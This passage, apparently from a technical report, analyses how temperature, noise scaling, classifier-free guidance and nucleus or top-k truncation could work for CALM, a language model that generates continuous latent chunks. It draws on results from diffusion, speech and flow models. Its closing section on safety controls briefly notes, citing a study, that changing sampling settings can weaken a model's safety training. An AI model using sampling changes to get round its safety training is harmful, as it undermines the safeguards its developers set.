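These tiny differences can change which token ranks first when two tokens have almost equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and greedy decoding. The output for one prompt changed at the 58th token when the server processed eight copies of the prompt together instead of one, but it did not change with 32 or 128 copies.

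Such changes can affect test results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% in 16-bit BF16 arithmetic, while there was almost no variation in 32-bit arithmetic. LMSYS describes another remedy: replacing the affected GPU routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of the number of requests.

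The same rounding differences can occur in CALM's Transformer, where they would slightly shift the latent vector. The decoder tolerates much larger shifts, so most shifts from rounding should leave the chunk unchanged. But if a vector is close to the boundary between two regions that decode to different chunks, a small shift could change the chunk, which would alter the context for the rest of the text. How often CALM's vectors fall that close to a boundary is unknown.

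The exact algorithm takes a variable number of draws. If chunks share a random-number stream, a rounding difference that causes one extra draw changes the noise for every later chunk. A developer can prevent this by computing each noise vector from the seed, the chunk's position and the draw's index.

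## Changing the noise or guidance inside the generative head

Methods that match draws need many draws for each chunk and cannot practically make CALM's text more varied. A developer who controls the model could instead change how the generative head makes a single draw. The simplest change is to multiply the noise vector by a constant, the noise scale, before it enters the head. A scale below 1 should make the draws more alike, and a scale above 1 should spread them out.

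The CALM paper suggests this as future work and gives no results for it. The available evidence comes from related models, most of which generate speech or images. (Worked examples without a cited source are again calculations, not published results.)

### When scaling the noise is exact

Suppose the head outputs a single number, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and the text so far determines μ and σ. The density of z is proportional to exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²). Raising this density to the power 1/T gives another Gaussian with the same mean and a variance of Tσ². Multiplying the noise by √T has the same effect, so T = 0.5 corresponds to a noise scale of 0.71. The rule also holds in 128 dimensions if the noise is Gaussian and the output depends on it linearly.

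CALM meets neither condition, because its head is a nonlinear network and its noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. A uniform density has the same height everywhere in its range, so raising it to a power and rescaling leaves it unchanged. If z depended linearly on one uniform number, correct tempering would leave its distribution the same at every temperature, but scaling the noise by 0.71 would shrink the range of z by 29%.

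### Why it fails with several possible chunks

The larger problem is that the distribution of latent vectors has many separate peaks, or modes, one for each likely chunk. Suppose the latent space has one dimension, the noise is standard Gaussian, and larger noise values always give larger outputs. Chunk A has probability 0.7 and lies to the left of chunk B, which has probability 0.3. The head must then map the lowest 70% of noise values to A, so the boundary between A and B is at ε = 0.524.

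At T = 0.5, the correct probabilities are 0.845 for A and 0.155 for B. With a noise scale of 0.707, the head produces B only when the original noise value exceeds 0.524 / 0.707, or 0.742, which happens 23% of the time. A's probability is therefore 0.77 instead of 0.845. A scale of 0.52 would be correct here, but if the two original probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the correct scale would be 0.57. So no fixed formula converts a temperature into a noise scale, even with only two chunks.

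With three chunks, shrinking the noise can make the model favor the least likely one. Suppose the left and right chunks each have probability 0.4 and the middle one has 0.2. The table shows how often the model outputs the middle chunk.

| Noise scale | Matching temperature (scale²) | Middle chunk, scaled noise | Middle chunk, exact temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 28% | 11% |
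| 0.5 | 0.25 | 39% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 69% | under 0.01% |

Shrinking the noise favors the chunks that the head produces from noise near zero, which here means the least likely chunk. The energy score does not directly train the head to map noise near zero to likely chunks, because it depends only on the distribution of outputs, not on which noise value produces which output.

### What zero noise produces

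A noise scale of zero makes the output deterministic, but the result can differ from greedy decoding. If chunks A and B are equally likely, zero noise is exactly on the boundary between the noise values that produce A and those that produce B. Because the head is a continuous function, its output there is a vector somewhere between A's vectors and B's. The decoder still turns this vector into four tokens, which may mix words from both chunks or form an unrelated chunk whose region lies between the two.

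A well-trained head rarely produces such vectors at the normal noise scale, but shrinking the noise makes them more common. Suppose 0.2% of noise values, all close to zero, fall into the gap. The share rises to 0.4% at a noise scale of 0.5, to 2% at 0.1 and to 20% at 0.01. Turning the noise down to avoid bad chunks could therefore produce more of them. The risk is greatest where the model is evenly divided. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, zero noise falls well inside A rather than in the gap.

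### Scaling only part of the noise

Shao and colleagues had already tried scaling the noise directly in EAR, the image generator whose energy-trained head CALM adapts, but this corrupted the images. A likely reason is that the head was never trained on such noise. EAR's noise vector has 64 entries between −0.5 and 0.5, and its length averages about 2.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. A noise scale of 0.7 reduces a typical length to about 1.6, more than five standard deviations below the average.

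In EAR, the noise affects each layer of the head in three ways:

h′ = (1 + scale(ε)) × norm(h) + shift(ε)

h_next = h + gate(ε) × FFN(h′)

Here h is the layer's input, norm standardizes it, and FFN is a small network. The shift is added to the values, while the scale and gate multiply them. Shao and colleagues multiplied only the shift by a constant, which they set to 0.7. This worked for images, but the method does not transfer directly to CALM. CALM's head starts from the noise and repeatedly mixes in the hidden state, so it has no separate shift to adjust.

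Shao and colleagues also changed the training loss by reducing the weight w of the energy score's spread term from 1 to 0.99 for the last 50 of 800 passes through the training data. In a one-dimensional case where the true answer is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the best model outputs 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.2/w. This is 0.702 at w = 0.99 and 0.75 at w = 0.8. Unlike noise scaling, lowering w always favors the more likely outcome. But each value of w requires a separately fine-tuned copy of the model, so users cannot adjust it for each request.

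The weight also cannot exceed 1, because the model could then raise its score without limit. For example, if a model outputs the true answer 95% of the time and a vector at distance R from it 5% of the time, its score with w = 1.1 is 0.0045R. The score therefore keeps rising as the wrong vector moves farther from the true answer. This means EAR's training method can reduce diversity but not increase it.

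### Heads that remove noise in steps

Diffusion and flow-matching heads start with a vector of Gaussian noise and turn it into a clean latent vector over several steps. At each step, the network estimates the direction in which the density of noisy vectors rises fastest. This direction is called the score, which is unrelated to the energy score. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step. Others solve an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the starting noise determines the result.

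MAR, an image generator from 2024, adds fresh noise at each sampling step and defines temperature as a constant that multiplies this noise. For a single Gaussian, a constant of √T gives the correct variance if the process starts from very strong noise and the steps are small. The method fails when the distribution has several modes. *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed this on simple one- and two-dimensional distributions, where the samples gathered in the central modes and missed the outer ones, much as in the three-chunk example. Xu and colleagues explain that the constant removes too much noise in the early steps, when the sampler should still be exploring, and too little in the late ones.

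Adding fresh noise also requires many small steps, so *DiTAR* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a temperature for the faster ODE samplers. DiTAR is a ByteDance speech model that generates short patches of continuous vectors, using 10 network passes per patch in the reported tests. Its temperature τ is the time at which random noise enters, with generation running from t = 1 to t = 0.

1. The sampler starts from a vector of zeros instead of random noise.
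2. It follows the ODE from t = 1 to t = τ, which involves no randomness.
3. It takes the network's current estimate of the clean vector and adds as much Gaussian noise as a vector normally contains at time τ.
4. It follows the ODE from there to t = 0.

The sampler starts from random noise as usual at τ = 1 but never adds any at τ = 0, which makes the result deterministic. Jia and colleagues call the τ = 0 case greedy sampling because zero is the most likely value of Gaussian noise. But the most likely noise doesn't always produce the most likely output. In one dimension, ODE paths cannot cross, so zero, the median of the noise, always leads to the median of the outputs, which is the least likely chunk in the three-chunk example.

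Jia and colleagues report that τ balances diversity against stability in speech. Setting τ = 1 gives ordinary sampling, so adjusting τ cannot make the output more varied than that.

### Rescaling the score

Xu and colleagues wanted to narrow a distribution without losing any of its modes. Their method, Temporal Score Rescaling, multiplies the score at each step by

r = (ησ² + 1) / (ησ²/k + 1)

where η is the ratio of signal to noise at that step, σ is the width of a mode, and k is the factor by which the user wants to reduce the variance. With σ = 1 and k = 2, the multiplier is about 1.05 when η = 0.1, 1.33 when η = 1 and 1.83 when η = 10. The method therefore hardly interferes while the noise is strong and has its full effect near the end. It needs no retraining and no extra network passes.

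For a single Gaussian equally wide in every direction, the formula is exact, and k corresponds to 1/T. For several well-separated modes, the formula narrows each one and leaves their probabilities unchanged. Xu and colleagues call this a local temperature, and it suits tasks in which nearby vectors represent similar answers. They found that narrower distributions improved depth estimates and slightly wider ones improved images.

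A local temperature would have almost no effect on CALM's text because, like GIVT's variance scaling, it leaves the probability of each chunk unchanged. At most, it might prevent some decoding errors by keeping vectors away from the edges of the regions that decode to each chunk.

In *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026) try to change the probabilities of the modes themselves. Multiplying the score by 1/T at every step corresponds to raising the density of the noisy vectors to the power 1/T. This gives each mode the right weight, but it also multiplies the variance around each mode by T. At T = 2, the vectors contain twice as much noise as the sampler's schedule specifies, and images come out blurry.

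To correct this, the sampler gives the network a noise variance smaller than the true one by a factor of T, so the two errors cancel. Li and colleagues tested the method on a mixture of three narrow Gaussians with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, drawing 10,000 samples at each temperature. The table shows the share of samples that fell in the largest mode.

| Temperature | Exact share | Measured share |
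|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.381 | 0.464 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The method can both sharpen and flatten the distribution, although it flattens it somewhat less than it should. The effect on real images was smaller. Li and colleagues measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. Raising the temperature in the early steps increased the score from 12.70 to 13.12 for Stable Diffusion XL, with no loss in how well the images matched the prompts. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the Vendi score rose from 12.21 to 12.43, but the score for matching the prompts fell from 0.924 to 0.897. Both gains in diversity are smaller than the reported error bars.

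In principle, a developer could apply this method to the version of CALM with a flow-matching head, which is slower and less accurate. But the method assumes that the modes are well separated and equally wide. If their widths differ, the method tempers latent density rather than chunk probability and gives narrow modes too much weight.

### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance makes the output depend more strongly on the prompt. During training, the program removes the prompt from a small share of the examples, often 10%, so that the model also learns to generate without one. When generating, it runs the network once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

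v = v_without + w × (v_with − v_without)

Here v is the network's output and w is the guidance weight. At w = 1 the formula gives ordinary sampling. Above 1, it approximately samples from a distribution proportional to

P(x | prompt)^w × P(x)^(1−w)

where P(x) is the probability of x without the prompt. If all outputs are equally likely without the prompt, this is the tempered distribution with T = 1/w. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. Suppose A has a probability of 0.7 with the prompt and 0.9 without it, while B has 0.3 with the prompt and 0.1 without it. At w = 2, guidance lowers A's probability to 0.38, whereas a temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 0.845. Guidance favors B because the prompt makes B more likely than it would otherwise be.

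Increasing the guidance scale, w, can improve text. *TextLDM* (2026) describes a model that generates all the latent vectors for a passage at once, then turns them into tokens with a separate decoder. On 100 children's stories, raising w from 3 to 7 increased the model's ROUGE-2 score, which measures word-pair overlap with the true continuation, from 6.7 to 8.1. At w = 8, the score fell to 7.7. *TextLDM* attributes the drop to reduced diversity but does not measure diversity.

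A head that needs only one pass can use guidance too. The program applies the same formula to the Transformer's hidden state, then runs the head once on the result. Ma and colleagues did this in their speech model, whose energy-trained head is similar to CALM's. When the model streamed speech, starting before it had received the full text, a speech recognizer got 6.0% of the words wrong without guidance and about 2% wrong at w = 1.5. Higher weights made the words slightly more accurate but the speech less natural, and at w = 2.5 the streamed speech sounded worse than with no guidance.

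Shao and colleagues measured EAR's quality by precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and its diversity by recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model generates. In the largest EAR model, guidance raised precision from 0.76 to 0.81 and lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.59. The model lost little diversity by this measure, but the result is for images of known object classes, not text.

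To use guidance, CALM would need to be trained with some prompts removed and to run the Transformer twice for each chunk. By the operation counts given earlier, running it twice would take about 1.5 times as much computation in CALM-M and 1.8 times as much in CALM-XL, compared with 23 to 50 times for a batch of 100 draws. A guidance weight below 1 might make the text more varied, but only by making it less relevant to the prompt.

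### Tempering flow models that compute token probabilities

At every step, flow models such as Lafa compute token probabilities, use them to take a weighted average of the token embeddings, and move the noisy vector toward that average. Dividing the token scores by T before taking the average seems a natural way to apply temperature. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) tests this rule at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2.

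The rule does not temper the model's distribution correctly, as Oba, Furuta and Okazaki (2026), in *BCT*, explain. By Bayes' rule, the probability of token x given the noisy vector z is

r(x | z) ∝ π(x) × q(z | x)

where π(x) is the token's probability given the context, and q(z | x) is the density of z among noisy versions of x. Raising r to the power 1/T sharpens both factors, although only π describes the language.

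Suppose the context gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, but the random noise makes the current vector three times as likely to have come from B. The network then gives A a probability of 0.44. Ordinary tempering at T = 0.5 lowers this to 0.38, because squaring the network's probabilities r also squares the evidence from the noise. Sharpening only the context probabilities π would instead raise A's probability to 0.645. Ordinary tempering at a low temperature can therefore raise the probability of an option that was ahead only because of the noise.

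Sharpening q creates another problem. It implies a different distribution of noisy vectors at each step, but the sampler still moves vectors as if nothing had changed, and the network never saw the new distribution in training. Oba and colleagues offer three corrections under the name Bayes-Consistent Tempering (BCT):

- BCT-E removes the extra power of q, so that only π is sharpened, and leaves the movement of the vectors unchanged.
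- BCT-P sharpens both factors and changes how the vectors move so that their movement matches the sharpened q.
- BCT-L also trains the network on noisy vectors from the sharpened distribution. This took 2,000 updates, or 0.8% of the number in the original training.

Oba and colleagues tested the corrections on S-FLM, which represents noisy tokens as points on a sphere. The model wrote short Python programs to solve the 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set. The table gives the percentage solved with one of two network designs. For a fair comparison with BCT-L, the model in the other columns also received an extra 2,000 updates of ordinary training.

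| Temperature | Ordinary tempering | BCT-E | BCT-P | BCT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| 0.8 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| 0.4 | 17.3 | 18.3 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| 0.2 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 16.6 | 25.1 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 3.9 | 27.0 |

Ordinary tempering stayed at 17% to 18% at T = 0.4 and below with both designs, while BCT-L kept improving as the temperature fell. With one design, BCT-P dropped to 3.9% at T = 0.1, where the noisy vectors differ most from those in training. With the other, it reached 27.8% at T = 0.2, higher than BCT-L at any temperature, and fell only to 17.0% at T = 0.1. A developer who can test several temperatures may therefore not need the additional training.

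When Oba and colleagues gave the model up to eight attempts at each problem, BCT-L still solved more problems than ordinary tempering at every temperature below 1, so lower diversity does not explain its advantage. BCT-L also did best on hard Sudoku puzzles, solving 46.8% of them at its lowest temperature, while ordinary tempering did slightly worse as the temperature fell.

The benefit depends on the type of flow. In a model with a different noise process, ordinary tempering worked well, reaching 32.6% on GSM8K at T = 0.3, and BCT-L raised the score only to 34.5%. BCT-E, which had been stable in S-FLM, solved almost no problems in this model at T = 0.2 and below.

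BCT does not apply to CALM because BCT needs both r(x | z) and a known formula for q(z | x). CALM's energy-trained head produces its vector in one pass, so there is no noisy vector z and no list of probabilities to correct. A flow-matching head does have noisy vectors, but it outputs only a direction of movement, which depends on an average over all possible chunks. Many different sets of chunk probabilities can have the same average, so the head would have to output the probabilities themselves for BCT to work. With CALM's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a list of all four-token chunks would need about 2^68 entries. Lafa is a better candidate because it already computes a probability for each token, though someone would first have to derive the correction for its noise process.

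Oba and colleagues note that BCT works on each position separately, as token temperature does in an ordinary model. Even where BCT applies, therefore, it does not temper the probability of the whole text, so its results provide little evidence about how chunk temperature would perform.

### Comparison with methods that only need samples

The table compares these methods with the exact algorithm and batch tempering. The costs are for generation and do not include training.

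| Method | Target below T = 1 | Extra computation | Requirements | Can raise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Exact chunk temperature | From a few draws to millions | Samples only | Not in practice |
| Batch tempering | Approximate chunk temperature | 23 to 50 times at N = 100 | Samples only | No |
| Noise scaling | Exact only for linear heads with Gaussian noise | None | Control of the noise | Yes, but with untrained inputs |
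| DiTAR's τ | No defined target | Almost none | A head that works in steps | No |
| Temporal Score Rescaling | Narrower modes with the same weights | Almost none | A head that works in steps | Only within modes |
| Time shifting | Approximate for separate, equally wide modes | Almost none | A head that works in steps | Yes |
| Guidance | Stronger dependence on the prompt | 1.5 to 1.8 times in CALM | Training with prompts removed | Only by weakening the prompt |
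| BCT-L | Approximate token temperature | No extra passes | Token probabilities and further training | Not tested |

The methods that need only samples work with any model that outputs text, including one available only through an API. The others require control over the model's internals or a provider that offers the setting.

For CALM's own head, the only options in the table besides matching draws are noise scaling and guidance. Noise scaling takes so little compute that it may be worth testing despite its flaws. A developer could choose contexts with only a few likely chunks, count how often each chunk appears at the normal noise scale and at a smaller one, and compare the second set of counts with what exact tempering would predict from the first. The test needs thousands of draws per context, but only has to be run once for each version of the model. Measuring only the overall collision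 rate would not be enough, because it also rises when the model repeats an unlikely chunk. In the three-chunk example, a noise scale of 0.25 raises the collision rate from 0.36 to 0.52, as successful sharpening might, but the model now outputs the originally least likely chunk most of the time.

Raising CALM's diversity is harder because a noise scale above 1 produces values outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5, which the head has never received as input. These inputs might produce unusual but sensible chunks, or vectors that decode to nonsense. A developer would have to check the quality of the text as well as its variety, since meaningless chunks also lower the collision rate.

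## Nucleus and top-k sampling without ranked probabilities

Lowering the temperature makes unlikely chunks rarer but never rules one out. Nucleus (top-p) and top-k sampling do rule chunks out, and to choose which, the sampler has to know how every chunk ranks against the others. Shao and colleagues give CALM a temperature algorithm but no algorithm for top-p or top-k, and no later paper seems to have supplied one. A developer can imitate truncation by counting draws, though the result often differs a lot from a true nucleus. (Worked examples without a cited source are calculations, not published results.)

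### What truncation needs to know

To apply temperature by matching draws, the sampler only has to draw the same chunk again. Truncation also depends on the probabilities of the other chunks. A chunk belongs in the top k only if fewer than k chunks are more probable, and for top-p the sampler must add up the probabilities of all the chunks ranked above it.

A procedure that can only draw samples from the model can't truncate exactly, even with an unlimited number of draws. Suppose it sometimes outputs chunk C, which is in the nucleus, after some finite series of draws. In another model, where C is less likely and falls outside the nucleus, the same draws are rarer but still possible, so the procedure will sometimes output C there too. Exact temperature sampling avoids this problem because it never has to reduce a probability to zero.

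Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because they thought temperature alone did not suppress the unreliable tail enough. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. Roughly, if a model's probabilities are never more than 0.001 too high, any token with a predicted probability above 0.001 has a true probability above zero. They also found a more precise test, but it relies on a known source of error in the softmax layer, and CALM's generative head has no such layer.

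It is unclear how much CALM loses without truncation. In La Rosa's tests at ordinary temperatures, truncation improved the more robust models by at most 3.3 percentage points, although the statistical uncertainty allows for a gain of up to 9. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, tested two models trained to follow instructions and one base model, which had only learned to continue text. On arithmetic tasks, only the base model got worse as the temperature rose, from 5.8% correct with greedy decoding to 3.8% at T = 1. CALM's published models are also base models, so they may need truncation more, but one model with such low scores is weak evidence. Both studies used questions with one checkable answer, while Holtzman and colleagues were concerned with long, open-ended text.

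### A nucleus built from counts

The natural substitute replaces each probability with a count. The following procedure is a construction for illustration, not a published method.

1. Draw N chunks and count how often each one appears.
2. Rank the chunks by count.
3. For top-p, keep the most frequent chunks until they make up a share p of the draws. For top-k, keep the k most frequent.
4. Output one of the kept chunks at random, in proportion to the counts.

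This works well if a few chunks hold nearly all the probability and their total is not close to p. For example, if A, B and C have the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and p = 0.75, a batch of 1,000 draws almost always gives the correct nucleus of A and B.

At p = 0.8 the procedure is unreliable, because the combined probability of A and B is exactly 0.8. In about 44% of batches of 100 draws, random variation leaves C in the nucleus, so the program outputs C about 10% of the time when it should never output C. A larger batch does not help, since the total is exactly at the cutoff. Exact ties should be rare in a real model, but near-ties also need many draws to resolve.

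Top-k, like the search for the most probable chunk, needs many draws to separate chunks with similar probabilities, but swapping two such chunks does little harm. The larger risk is that the batch contains too few repeated chunks to fill the list. If k is 40 and only 15 chunks appear more than once, the other 25 places go to chunks that appeared once, which the counts cannot rank.

### How much probability the draws have missed

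Chunks that appear exactly once, called singletons, can also be used to estimate the total probability of the chunks missing from the batch. This Good–Turing estimate is the number of singletons divided by the number of draws. Alan Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025, *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*).

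To see why it works, imagine making 101 draws and setting one aside at random. The chunk set aside is missing from the other 100 exactly when it is a singleton among the 101. The expected share of singletons in 101 draws therefore equals the expected unseen probability after 100. *Forking* (2026) gives this identity in the form

E[singletons in N + 1 draws] / (N + 1) = Σ P(x)(1 − P(x))^N

The program has only N draws, so its estimate equals, on average, the total probability of the outcomes still unseen after N − 1 draws. At N = 100, the difference from the value after N draws is negligible.

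If 40 of 100 draws are chunks that appear only once, chunks the program has not seen have roughly 40% of the total probability. If 10 other chunks appear exactly twice, a formula that Chang and colleagues tested in simulations gives a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 55%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a looser guarantee that holds for every distribution. At 95% confidence, it limits the error to 52 percentage points for 100 draws and 5 points for 10,000.

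Even if unseen chunks held only 25% of the probability, the chunks in the batch would hold 75%, and a nucleus with p = 0.9 would have to include chunks that the program has never drawn. The batch therefore cannot identify that nucleus. The counting procedure does not detect this problem, because the shares of the observed chunks always add up to 1. It keeps the 60 draws that belong to repeated chunks, adds an arbitrary 30 of the 40 singletons, and treats the result as the 0.9 nucleus.

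This nucleus removes little of the tail. Suppose the least probable tenth of the distribution is 1,000 bad chunks with a probability of 0.01% each. An exact 0.9 nucleus would exclude them all. In the batch, bad chunks account for about 10 of the 40 singletons. The procedure discards 10 singletons at random, so on average 7.5 bad ones remain among the 90 draws it keeps. The chance of outputting a bad chunk falls only from 10% to 8.3%.

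A program can at least detect the problem. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies the Good–Turing estimate to repeated answers from language models, grouped by meaning. One of its formulas multiplies each observed share by the estimated coverage, which is one minus the share of singletons. In the example, the corrected shares add up to 0.6, so the program can detect that they total less than 0.9. If every draw is different, the estimated coverage is zero and the counts provide no ranking.

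More draws would increase the coverage, but slowly. The number of chunks that appeared exactly twice can be used to estimate how slowly. If there are 10 such chunks in 100 draws, the next draw should reduce the unseen probability by about 0.2 percentage points. At that rate, going from 40% to 10% would take another 150 draws, but it would actually take more because the rate falls as the likelier chunks turn up.

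The closest published work is *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), which uses only samples from a language model to build a set of answers that contains the correct one with, say, 90% probability. The method keeps sampling answers to a question as long as each new draw reduces the total probability of unseen answers enough. If the draws don't cover enough, it adds the label "Everything Else", which stands for every answer it has not seen. This keeps the guarantee valid, but the set no longer narrows down the answer. The label would be useless for truncation because it includes the tail that the nucleus should exclude.

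Low coverage is probably common in CALM. By the earlier estimate, two draws from a small CALM model match about 1.25% of the time. The average unseen probability after N draws is then at least (1 − 0.0125)^N, or 28% for N = 100. The true average is probably higher, because a few predictable contexts produce most of the matches. Larger models should match more often, but Shao and colleagues did not publish their four-token scores separately.

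### Dropping chunks that appear too rarely

The batch method for low temperatures already includes a cruder form of truncation. At T = 1/3, a chunk is eligible only if it appears at least three times in the batch. If no chunk does, the program lowers the requirement. The table shows how often a chunk would appear at least three times in a batch of 200.

| Probability of the chunk | Average copies in 200 draws | Chance of at least three copies |
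|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 8% |
| 1% | 2 | 32% |
| 2% | 4 | 76% |
| 5% | 10 | 99.8% |

The cutoff is gradual and lies between 1% and 2%, but it depends on the batch size. With 1,000 draws, a chunk with a probability of 0.5% qualifies 88% of the time, compared with 8% for the smaller batch. This truncation is a side effect of the finite batch and disappears as the batch grows.

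A developer could use the count requirement without the temperature by dropping every chunk with fewer than m copies and choosing among the rest in proportion to their counts. If one chunk has ten copies and another has three, the batch method at T = 1/3 gives them weights of 120 and 1, so it outputs the second less than 1% of the time. Sampling in proportion to the counts would output it 23% of the time.

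Dropping singletons removes the tail much better than the count-based nucleus does. In the example with 1,000 bad chunks, any of them appears twice in only about 5% of batches, and even then the program rarely outputs it. The chance of outputting a bad chunk falls from 10% to about 0.2%. However, this method also removes the other 30 singletons, which may be good. Only 60 of the 100 draws remain, so the truncation is closer to p = 0.6 than to the intended 0.9.

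The count requirement also removes the most when many continuations are plausible, whereas a true nucleus grows in those contexts, which preserves variety. With 500 equally good chunks and 200 draws, only about four chunks reach three copies. Those chunks vary by chance from batch to batch, so repeated runs still produce varied text. In even flatter contexts, no chunk meets the requirement, and the batch method may stop truncating.

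Min-p, another common truncation method, may be easier to imitate by counting draws. La Rosa explains that it keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the largest one, so the sampler does not need a running total. With a fraction of 0.05 and 100 draws, if the most frequent token appears 30 times, the cutoff is 1.5 and every token drawn only once is removed. If it appears only four times, the cutoff is 0.2 and every drawn token is kept. Min-p from counts therefore removes tokens only when one token is clearly the most frequent. Top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest, has no counterpart because the generative head has no logits.

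### Chunk nuclei and token nuclei

Even an exact nucleus over chunks would differ from an ordinary model's token nucleus. If an ordinary sampler keeps exactly 0.9 of the probability at each of four tokens, the four-token chunks it can still produce hold 0.9^4, or about 0.656, of the original probability. A chunk nucleus with p = 0.9 keeps 0.9 of it, so the same setting truncates less in CALM. To match this, the ordinary sampler would have to keep about 0.974 of the probability at each token.

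A token nucleus usually keeps more than p of the probability, because the last token it adds takes the total past the threshold. When one token has a probability of 0.99, for example, a 0.9 nucleus keeps all 0.99. Over four tokens, the ordinary sampler therefore keeps at least 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 of the probability, and the exact amount depends on the text.

Token top-p and chunk top-p can keep different chunks even when p is chosen so that both retain the same total probability. In the earlier two-token example, *a* has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while *b* has a probability of 0.4 and only one. At p = 0.5, token top-p keeps only *a* as the first token, so it can never output the chunk that starts with *b*, even though that chunk is the most probable. Chunk top-p keeps the *b* chunk and two that start with *a*, for a total probability of 0.52, so it outputs the *b*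 chunk 77% of the time.

A developer could also count one token at a time, which would imitate ordinary top-p more closely. Single tokens repeat much more often than whole chunks. For the small CALM model, the estimated match rate is about 22% for single tokens and 1.25% for chunks, so 100 draws should give a much better estimate of the first token's distribution than of the chunk's. But for the second token, the program can use only the draws that start with the first token it chose. By the fourth, few or none of the original draws may be left, and the program would have to make many more.

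### Restricting the noise does not produce a nucleus

Another approach truncates the input noise instead of the output. It comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a noise vector into an image in one pass, much as CALM's head produces a latent vector. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained GANs with Gaussian noise as input. When generating images, they redrew every noise entry whose magnitude exceeded a chosen threshold, which they called the truncation trick. Lower thresholds gave better but less varied images.

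Truncation caused visible artifacts in images from some of the larger models because they had not been trained on truncated noise. With ordinary training, truncation worked on only 16% of the models. This rose to 60% when Brock and colleagues added a penalty to encourage the network's output to change smoothly with the noise.

As with noise scaling, the center of the noise distribution does not necessarily produce the most probable output. *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (2017) applies the same correction for stretching that normalizing flows use. If the generator strongly stretches the region around the center, the outputs there have low density even though the noise has high density.

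CALM's noise is uniform, so it has no high-density center to select. The possible noise vectors fill a cube with a volume of 1, and the probability of a chunk is the volume of the part of the cube that decodes to it, wherever that part lies. The truncation trick redraws any entry outside a smaller range around zero. In CALM, this produces uniform noise over the smaller range, so it has the same effect as noise scaling, which multiplies the original noise by a constant.

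Restricting the noise range can remove the most probable chunks, which a nucleus would keep. In the earlier three-chunk example, the outer chunks each have probability 0.4 and the middle one has 0.2, so a nucleus with p = 0.8 would remove only the middle chunk. Restricting uniform noise to the middle fifth of its range would instead remove both outer chunks.

Experiments with images also indicate that noise density is a poor basis for truncation. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) compares seven forms of truncation in StyleGAN, a face generator that first maps its noise to an intermediate vector. Truncating the noise gave a clearly worse balance of quality and variety than most methods that truncated the intermediate vectors. For the intermediate vectors, rejecting those with a low estimated density worked better than rejecting those far from the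 average, and moving outliers to the edge of the permitted region instead of rejecting them worked better still.

CALM's latent vectors are less suited to these methods. The density estimate for StyleGAN was a single Gaussian, while the vectors for plausible chunks form many separate clusters. A more accurate estimate would still favor chunks with narrow clusters over equally probable chunks with wide ones, because narrow clusters have higher latent density. The same objection applies to *Polarity Sampling* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022), which uses the generator's derivatives to correct for stretching and can direct sampling toward the peaks of the output density.

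A check on the latent vector could still catch one kind of error, in which the head produces a vector between the regions of plausible chunks. The program could decode the vector to four tokens, encode those tokens, and measure the distance between the original vector and the mean the encoder outputs. Vectors that the encoder itself produces are typically about 3.4 units from their mean, so a much larger distance would suggest this error. No one seems to have tested this check in CALM. It would not replace a nucleus, because the encoder ignores the surrounding text, and a chunk that makes no sense in context can have a normal vector.

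## Safety controls that change the output distribution

Companies that run language models edit token probabilities for safety as well as style. They ban words, force the output into a valid format, combine the model with a more cautious one, and add watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify generated text. CALM has no token probabilities to edit, but a program can still draw a chunk, inspect it and reject it. Rejection can apply a rule exactly if the rule depends only on the text of the chunk. It generally fails if the rule depends on how probable the chunk is. (Worked examples without a cited source are again calculations, not published results.)

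### Sampling settings and refusals

The sampling settings that developers recommend for their models vary widely. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) lists a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, both with a top-p of 0.95. Changing these settings can make a model's safety training less effective.

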